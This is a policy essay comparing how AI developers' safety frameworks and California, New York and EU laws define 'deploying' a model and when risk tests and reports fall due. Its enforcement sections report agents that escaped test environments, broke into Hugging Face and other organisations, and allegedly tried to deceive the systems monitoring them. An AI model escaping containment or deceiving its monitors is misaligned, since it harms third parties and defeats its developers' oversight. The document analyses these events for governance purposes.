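In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under frontier AI laws. It applies to models that the company "has deployed externally", and "in some cases internally" where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Read literally, this wording covers a model only after its release, but the tests are due before release, so it is presumably a drafting slip. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go further than the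 law requires.

OpenAI gave its clearest account on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

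Under this scheme, regular use by staff clearly counts as a deployment and has its own review. The order of the tests also suits the different risks of staff and public use.

However, this scheme is in a blog post, while the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers only some internal agents. The post also makes the end of research an important date, which the company controls.

OpenAI has also started to address the training stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training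 AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. Working out when OpenAI's duties begin therefore requires reading two frameworks and two posts together, and the posts have the earliest starting points.

### Tests based on computing power or the calendar

A company can also avoid the word "deployment" by requiring tests whenever a model has improved by a certain amount. Anthropic did this in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes. The policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure based on computing power) of the last model assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The officer in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

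Rules like these apply even if a company calls a model "experimental" or lets only staff use it. Their weakness is that a company can launch a new model without a full assessment if the model falls below both limits. Anthropic promised preliminary tests to check this, but only "as needed". It replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026, so that version no longer describes what Anthropic promises, but it does show that a company can write such a rule.

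METR found some rule on the timing or frequency of tests in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft runs an initial assessment during the main phase of training, after that phase and before deployment, then assesses the model again at least every six months. Magic, which develops coding models, promised to test for dangerous capabilities before "publicly deploying" a model that surpasses the current frontier in coding. Because of the word "publicly", the promise doesn't cover use by staff and probably doesn't cover private trials.

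Meta first tests an early version of the model, then tests further if its abilities are strong enough to be worrying. It also considers whether the risk will stay within Meta's limits once the model is "deployed or released" as intended. Using both verbs suits Meta, which has published model weights, because a company can release a model for other people to run without operating a service itself. The first tests do not depend on either event, so the choice of verb matters little for them.

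### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring, from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could improve considerably by adopting each other's practices.

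These scores measure what companies have written down, not how well they test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good private practices and a vague framework could score badly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Google's version 3.1 and Anthropic's latest policy appeared after the scoring.

The gap between the best companies and the rest was much wider on how often they promise to test. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a period of time and an increase in computing power, and Naver scored 90%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. METR's count looks more favourable because METR checked only whether a framework had some rule on timing, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule.

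The Seoul signatories did not quite promise to test on a regular schedule, however. A company that tested every model thoroughly before launch, but never at fixed intervals, could keep its promise and still score badly on this criterion. Anthropic's perfect score also did not mean that it had promised a full assessment before every launch. The result is better evidence that most companies had no plan to retest models over time than that they were failing to test new ones.

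### When companies publish the results

The frameworks are less precise about publication. Google sets no date for publishing its test results. It aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that Google has not dealt with. This is a much narrower promise than a public report on every model. Google's framework therefore still does not meet the parliamentarians' demand for a publication timetable, even though the company now defines external deployment.

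OpenAI's promise to publish information about "major deployments" has no deadline either. OpenAI was more specific in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the 2025 version, where it promised to publish findings "with each frontier model release". It said it had already done this for several products, including deep research. But it had published its report on deep research about three weeks after the launch, so "with" apparently allows some delay. The promise is also limited to frontier models, and that same month OpenAI declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was not one.

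In the newer framework, OpenAI commits to publishing details of its assessments "when a model launches". This is not a firm rule, because it is unclear whether a preview counts as a launch. OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

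In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports "when we deploy a model". The policy carefully defined when to test, but publication still depended on the meaning of "deploy".

### A public preview under each framework

The invented timetable illustrates these differences. The company's staff start using the model on day 0, and selected customers get it on day 40. The tests end on day 50, a public preview opens on day 60, the report appears on day 90, and general availability follows on day 100.

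Google's framework counts both the customer trial and the later preview as external deployments. The assessment was due before the trial began on day 40, so the company finished ten days late. If its governance body had classified the trial as low-risk, an internal decision the company does not have to announce, the assessment would have been due by day 60 and the company would have finished ten days early.

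OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no stated exception for small trials, so day 40 is again the natural deadline. If the model is an agent that substantially advances the frontier, the tests were due before staff began using it, and the company was 50 days late. Only the automated tests are compulsory for every covered model, so a company that ran those in the first week and spent the rest of the time on deep dives would be in a much better position than one that had tested nothing by day 40.

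Under Anthropic's former policy, whether testing is due depends on how much computing power and fine-tuning have gone into the model since the last full assessment, not on the preview. Meta's first tests would presumably have taken place well before day 60, since they use an early version of the model. xAI's framework sets no date by which the company should have tested the model.

The report's timing is harder to judge. It could not be late under Google's framework. Under OpenAI's newer framework, it would be 30 days late if the preview counts as the launch, but 10 days early if general availability does.

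So most of these frameworks would prevent a company from postponing its tests by calling a public release a preview, but they would do much less to prevent it from postponing its report that way.

### Changing the rules

Companies can change the definitions they write. Many revisions are reasonable, because models and testing methods change quickly, and Google's switch from "for" to "prior to" was an improvement. But Google's list of changes in version 3.1 does not mention that switch or the extra condition for later versions of a model, though it covers matters such as new capability levels, stronger security and "more detail" on risk management. Readers have to compare the two texts to notice either change.

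Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. In August 2025, for example, xAI removed its draft framework's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

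In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By August 2026, its internal evaluations suggested that its Astra model might already meet that level for cyber capabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still preparing the update at the time.

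OpenAI restricted the model, as the framework's approach to Critical capabilities would suggest. It could do so without deciding whether Astra was deployed, because its duties at that level begin during development. But it was still deciding which safeguards would be good enough when the model was already finished or nearly finished.

In its newer framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. That is more than many companies offer, but OpenAI could still change the stage at which testing is due, release a model under the new rule and announce the change a few weeks later.

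## How California, New York and the European Union define the term

A company can change its safety framework at any time, but in California a large developer that breaks its current framework breaks the law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The act also defines "deploy", and New York has copied the definition. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same models, but its requirements have a different trigger, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models that escaped during tests in 2026.

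### California's third-party rule

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), treats a frontier model as deployed once its developer makes it "available to a third party" to use, change, copy or combine with other programs. One outside user is enough, whether or not they pay and whatever the company calls the release. The definition doesn't cover use by the company's own staff or third-party access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so a company can send a model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing without deploying it.

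The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A model card is enough if it contains all the required information. For smaller developers, this is mostly practical information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

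The voluntary pledges lack this deadline. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's report would have been due on 25 March 2025, the day the public got access. The short card Google published 22 days later would have been late, and it would have been incomplete because it left out the dangerous-capability results.

SB 53 also includes most of what the British parliamentarians asked of Google. Its definition of deployment covers more than public access, and it sets a due date for reports. But a company only has to describe how far outside evaluators were involved, without naming them or giving the dates of their tests.

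SB 53's duty to test is less direct. A large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and must then follow that process, but the law doesn't list any tests it must run before deployment. Google's framework allows the company to skip the full assessment for small, low-risk releases to outsiders. California would still count such a release as deployment, so Google would have to issue a report, but it could presumably say there that it had made no assessment.

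The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its other models were better, but that argument would fail for any model above the threshold. A very capable model trained with less computation than that falls outside the law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and two related terms, but this requirement does not cover the definition of "deploy."

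A report is also due for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The legislature did not define the phrase but required each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to qualify. A company that sets a high threshold can release several improved versions without a new report, as long as it treats them as versions of an existing model and follows its own rule.

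The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to large developers that publish no compliant report, make misleading statements about their frameworks, fail to report a serious incident or break their own frameworks. For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is probably a smaller deterrent than the publicity of a lawsuit.

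### Whether "experimental" fits the exception

Google explained, in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that it releases experimental models to gather feedback and improve them. That sounds a lot like "developing or evaluating", so a company could try to use California's exception for a public experimental release.

The wording gives the argument some support because the exception depends on the primary purpose of making the model available, but the text doesn't specify whose purpose counts. Google may have wanted feedback, while most of its users presumably wanted help with their work. If only the company's purpose matters, a developer that collected feedback systematically and promised to replace the model soon could plausibly argue that the exception applies.

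The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not been deployed because Google was still gathering feedback would be weak. Companies learn from users after almost every release, so if gathering feedback were enough, hardly any release would count as deployment. The word "primary" in the definition means that evaluation has to be the main reason for giving people access. Google had promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and offered it to paying subscribers on the first day. Once developers could pay to run finished products on it, it would have been very hard to call their access an evaluation.

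SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. One purpose is to give the public timely information about frontier models, and a broad exception for experimental releases would defeat it.

A small closed trial fits the exception much better. If a company has 20 invited testers sign confidentiality agreements and write reports, evaluation is plainly the main purpose. A trial is harder to classify when selected customers do real work and also send comments. Google said that feedback from Gemini 4 Carbon's first users would help it improve the safeguards, but those users were already finding unknown flaws in real software. That looks more like use than evaluation, so a report on Carbon was probably due on 28 October 2026, assuming the model was above the computing threshold.

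A company doesn't have to tell anyone that it is relying on the exception. The public may not learn of a trial until the model is generally released, and by then a dispute about the earlier date would matter less.

In the invented timetable, the report is 50 days late in California if the selected customers mainly use the model for their own work, and 30 days late if they mainly evaluate it.

### "Extensive" use by staff

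SB 53 covers internal use separately. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The legislature did not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees using a model, the hours it works or the importance of its tasks. Counting employees would include a thousand people who use a model to summarise emails but not a dozen researchers who have it run experiments all night, though the researchers may be creating more risk. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working far more hours than people, and its use of AI was extensive by any measure. It is much harder to tell on which day a particular new model came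 into extensive use.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. In the invented timetable, staff use the model for 60 days before release, so a company on the three-month schedule could start using a model and release it before sending in its summary.

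These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. That protects sensitive information about unreleased models but also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has sent one. California requires a public report when the first customer gets a model, and a private one at some point while staff are using it.

### New York's version and a federal proposal

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of "deploy" matches California's word for word, including the exception for development and evaluation (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both laws also set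 the same deadline for the transparency report and use the phrase "use it extensively internally" without defining it.

New York differs mainly in supervision. Developers need the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, though both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office can write rules to implement the act, so it could perhaps settle what "extensively" means without new legislation.

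The act has one trigger that leaves almost no room for argument. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement would be due well before any launch and earlier than anything else the act requires, but it is also the least demanding requirement, because it covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

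A first violation of the main duties can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. The original act set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Failing to file the disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to join a federal testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems. Under the bill, only access outside the developer's custody counts as deployment, so staff could use a model indefinitely without triggering the requirement. The word "custody" might also cause disputes, because most customers use models that stay on the developer's servers. The sponsors presumably meant to cover those customers, but California's phrase "available to a third party"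 covers them more clearly.

### What counts as reaching the European market

The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a hospital that uses a chatbot (European Commission, *Article 3*). The company that develops the system and brings it to market is instead called the "provider". A provider's duties depend on whether it has placed something on the market or put it into service.

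"Placing on the market" means making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", free or for payment. A free public preview in the EU therefore counts, even if the company calls it experimental. A trial with selected customers should also count if at least one of them is in the EU, because the definition has no minimum number of users. But if a company first releases a model only in the United States, its EU duties start later.

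The EU AI Act doesn't treat "testing in real-world conditions" as placing a system on the market if the company meets the conditions in two other articles. The act's definitions refer to written testing plans and participants' informed consent. A company would be unlikely to meet such conditions by opening a website to the public and labelling the model "experimental".

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most do so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act. Signatories send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they place the model on the market. They can take up to 15 more working days if they first send an interim report and the office believes they are acting in good faith.

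Signatories to the Code send their report to the regulator and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Developers publish the report that California requires. European regulators may therefore know much more about a model than Californians can read, or much less.

### Staff use and research under the European act

"Putting into service" covers supplying an AI system to its first user, or supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", which seems to include use by a company's own staff. But the definition applies to AI systems, such as a coding assistant, not to the general-purpose models inside them. The article on the act's scope, quoted by Better Regulation, likewise covers providers that put systems into service, but covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market.

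Apollo Research finds this objection to covering internal use unpersuasive. It argues that staff inside frontier companies normally use a model as part of a system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, the act covers a company's new model once the company builds it into an internal coding agent, even if it hasn't yet sold the model to anyone.

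According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the same recital exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if it is used only for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to what the company supplies to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. A model that only schedules meetings would clearly qualify, but one that writes most of the code for a company's products is hard to call inessential. The company could argue that people could still write the code without it, but more slowly.

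Apollo's reading is plausible but depends heavily on a recital, which can guide the interpretation of EU law but cannot create duties. The definition also refers to own use "in the Union", and much of the internal use at issue takes place in California. The act does cover foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU, so the Commission could argue that code written by an internal agent in San Francisco and sold in Europe is such output. That argument would be a stretch without a court ruling to support it.

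The act has two research exemptions, which Mishcon de Reya quotes. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any AI system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to Recital 25 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

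Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 narrows this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. A model that staff are still testing but also use to write the company's software would therefore be excluded under a literal reading of Article 3, but not under Recital 97.

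### Four cases under each law

The table assumes that each model is powerful enough for the law to cover it and that its developer is large. New York's rules apply from 2027.

| Case | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public "experimental" release | Counts as deployment; public report due by the first day | Counts as placing on the market if people in the EU get access; report due to the AI Office |
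| Trial with selected customers | Counts unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Counts if the company supplies a customer in the EU commercially, unless it qualifies as real-world testing |
| Daily use by staff | Does not count; review due before "extensive" use, and regular confidential summaries | Disputed; depends on Recital 97, the internal-process exception and where the use takes place |
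| Model escapes its test environment | Does not count; incident report due only if the harm or deception is serious enough | Disputed; depends on the research exemption |

All three laws cover public experimental releases, so the "experimental" label, which caused much argument in 2025, now makes little difference to when a report is due. The laws are also reasonably clear about customer trials, although California's exception leaves some room for dispute. They are much weaker on the two cases where the company has not chosen to give an outsider access.

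Under the American laws, a company deploys a model by making it available, so the escape fits the definition poorly. A model that breaks into another company's servers has reached a third party, but its developer didn't offer it for use. Calling the escape a deployment wouldn't help much anyway, because the transparency report would have been due when the model escaped, and the developer may not have known about the escape then.

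Officials use these words loosely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the model and said it never meant to release it, so the model was not deployed under California's definition.

### Enforcement in California

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly accused a company of breaking SB 53's publication duty. The best-known allegation under the law is that a company broke its duty to follow its own framework.

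In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against a misaligned model, and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment.

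OpenAI denied any violation. It said its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

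The dispute was over which safeguards OpenAI had to have in place by the time it deployed the model. Nobody disputed that it had deployed the model or that it had published a report on time. A clear legal definition of "deploy" fixes the date on which rules apply, but under SB 53 the company still writes most of those rules. If OpenAI's wording was ambiguous, that helped the company, since the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation.

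The state's largest action against an AI developer so far relies on other legal grounds. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office accusing the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

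None of these three reports mentions SB 53. The older laws suit the case better because they don't depend on whether OpenAI had deployed anything. SB 53's duty to report incidents could apply to a test, but its threshold is high. The duty covers death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

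The Hugging Face breach might meet the last description. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and Bonta alleges that its models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. But the state would have to show that this deception was connected to the breach and increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI may also have already reported the breach to the state, but the public wouldn't necessarily know because such reports are confidential.

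In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by having SB 53 require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the rules might be needed. For now, SB 53 covers only developers that train models above its computing threshold, which limits the number of small companies affected.

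### The European inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, within days of Anthropic's disclosure.

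The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission didn't name the recipients. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

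Some legal experts then questioned whether the act applied, arguing that it covers only models already on the market, not those still being tested, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

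The lawyers' reading of Article 2(8) is simpler. The article exempts testing before a model reaches the market, with no exception for tests that go wrong. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out, but the act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. OpenAI meant to keep its test isolated, and nobody intended the models to attack Hugging Face. The official's position makes sense as policy, since an escaped model can harm people even if it is still a prototype. It is harder to find in the text, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it.

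The Commission has a better argument for at least one of the two models OpenAI tested. CBS News described only one of them as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe when OpenAI tested it, the exemption for testing before market release would not obviously cover it. OpenAI could reply that it tested a modified version with weaker refusals, which it never sold. The outcome might then depend on whether the two versions count as the same model, much as California's reporting requirement depends on whether a new version is "substantially modified".

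The Commission could also focus on the companies' risk management instead of the escape. Article 55 of the act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from developing or selling those models. Both companies have such models on the market. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. This route seems the most promising because the Commission would not need to show that the escaped models had reached the market. It would still have to explain why Article 2(8) doesn't protect the research.

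On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not found either company in breach. If it does, it can fine the company up to 3% of its annual sales, a maximum that for either company would be far more than SB 53's $1 million.

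## Why an undefined term weakens a pledge, and the case for leaving it open

California, New York and the EU have each more or less defined the event that makes a company's report due, but the Seoul commitments still don't define "deploying". This arguably weakens the pledge. If a company decides for itself whether it has deployed a model, outsiders can't show that it broke its word. Renaming a release is then easier than delaying it, and a company that delays anyway loses ground to its rivals. A breach that nobody can prove does little harm to a company's reputation, which is the only sanction behind a voluntary pledge.

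All of this is plausible, but only parts of it have much evidence behind them.

### From a missing definition to a weak promise

Companies do decide for themselves. Google decided that an experimental release didn't yet need a model card, and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", as Nolan reported. Neither company needed anyone's agreement, though both had signed the Seoul commitments.

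Outsiders also appear to struggle to prove a breach. Even PauseAI, which had a strong incentive to accuse Google of one, claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of the paragraph on assessment before deployment.

Researchers have had similar trouble with the White House pledges. Two members of Wang's team separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The team named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements.

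A definition alone wouldn't have settled the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, though, because Google hasn't published the dates of its tests.

It is fairly safe to infer that a company loses less by giving a model a new label than by delaying its release, since a label takes one word in an announcement and a delay can lose the company weeks of sales. But there is no public evidence that any company has chosen a label to escape a test, and Google had an ordinary reason to call its model experimental.

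The claim about rivals is mostly inference too, but the companies' documents show they worry about it. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google's framework let the company justify a deployment partly by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. If several companies have clauses like these, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

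This competitive pressure would exist even if every term were defined. A precise promise might increase it, because a company would have fewer ways to keep up with rivals without openly breaking its word. Competition therefore gives a company a reason to stretch its pledge, and an undefined term makes that possible.

The argument against undefined terms goes too far on reputation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that such policies work partly because it is "embarrassing" for a company to miss a standard it has set itself. That embarrassment depends on other people being able to see the failure. But Google attracted months of bad publicity over Gemini 2.5 Pro while "deploying" remained undefined, and it published the model card for its next major model on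 launch day. The publicity may not have been the cause, but it is hard to argue that the undefined term had removed all reputational pressure.

### What the compliance studies can show

If vague wording causes companies to break promises, we would expect them to keep precise promises more often than vague ones. Wang and colleagues' scores allow a rough check of this and show no clear pattern.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Wording can't explain this gap, because all 16 signed nearly the same text.

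Comparing the promises suggests that companies scored well where publishing helped them sell the product, however the promise was worded. Only Google and Inflection got credit for "empowering" their trust and safety teams, a very vague promise, and only Anthropic got credit for a programme to detect insider threats, a fairly specific one. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces.

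A vague commitment could also raise a company's score. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, so Meta got the point for "protecting children" because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company may therefore score higher on a vague promise than on a strict one for the same behaviour.

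The study also has no baseline, so it can't show whether signing the pledge changed what any company did. Stelling and colleagues can't answer the question with their scores for safety frameworks, because they deliberately gave lower marks for discretionary language.

The Seoul commitments allow a better comparison because the same companies made both a loose promise about "deploying" and a definite promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then never published one, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling and colleagues name only six, but on either count a large minority broke the promise even though it was clear what they had to publish and by when.

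Clear wording evidently didn't make those companies comply, but it made their failure easy to establish, because anyone can look for the document and see that it's missing. Nobody could draw up a similar list of companies that deployed a model before assessing it. On this evidence, a definition makes a breach easier to prove, but it is unclear whether it makes one less likely.

### Five parts of a checkable promise

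Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A promise about timing should also specify who acts, what they do, what event triggers the duty, the deadline, and what proof they publish.

The table gives each text one point for each part it settles, half a point for each part it partly settles, and zero for each part it leaves open. It covers only the reporting pledge from the White House commitments and only the transparency report from SB 53.

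| Part | Seoul, paragraph I | White House reporting pledge | PauseAI's demands | SB 53's report duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | 1: each signatory | 1: each signatory | 1: Google DeepMind | 1: the developer |
| What they do | ½: assess risks, with no tests named | 1: report on listed topics | ½: publish reports, contents left open | 1: publish a report with listed contents |
| Trigger | 0: "deploying", undefined | ½: a "significant" public release | 1: public access | 1: access for a third party, with an exception for evaluation |
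| By when | ½: before the trigger, whenever that is | 0: no deadline | ½: Google chooses a timetable | 1: by the day of deployment |
| Proof | 0: none | ½: the report, without test dates | 1: testers' names and test dates | ½: summary of results, without testers' names or test dates |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4½ |

The scores are judgements, and weighting them equally is crude. Someone who cared most about proof could reasonably rank PauseAI UK's demands above the Californian law.

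The totals also don't measure how much each text would protect anyone. Of the four, only Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments calls for a company to assess a model's risks before release. The other three call for disclosure. The promise that matters most for safety is therefore the hardest to check, and a company could score perfectly on the other three after very little testing.

A published date is also a claim the company makes about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets a higher standard of proof, in which outsiders verify a company's safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor with that access could find out when the tests ended, even under a badly worded pledge, but would still have to choose a meaning for "deploying" before saying whether they ended in time.

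### Karnofsky's case for starting vague

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the best defence of loose early promises. He argues that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He calls the early safety frameworks a "minimum viable product". He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

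Karnofsky thinks that mature risk management for AI could take decades, so a company that waits until it can write a rigorous promise will probably make none in the meantime. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators can measure effects they chose in advance, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems that don't exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly reports a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field.

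Some later events support him. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help, on subjects such as biological weapons. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal helped to get it. Google also defined external deployment after a public dispute about the missing term. That is roughly how improvement through use should work, although the definition came almost two years after Seoul.

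But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that of the 306 existing commitments that had changed materially, 75% had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The paper traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Companies also added 173 new commitments.

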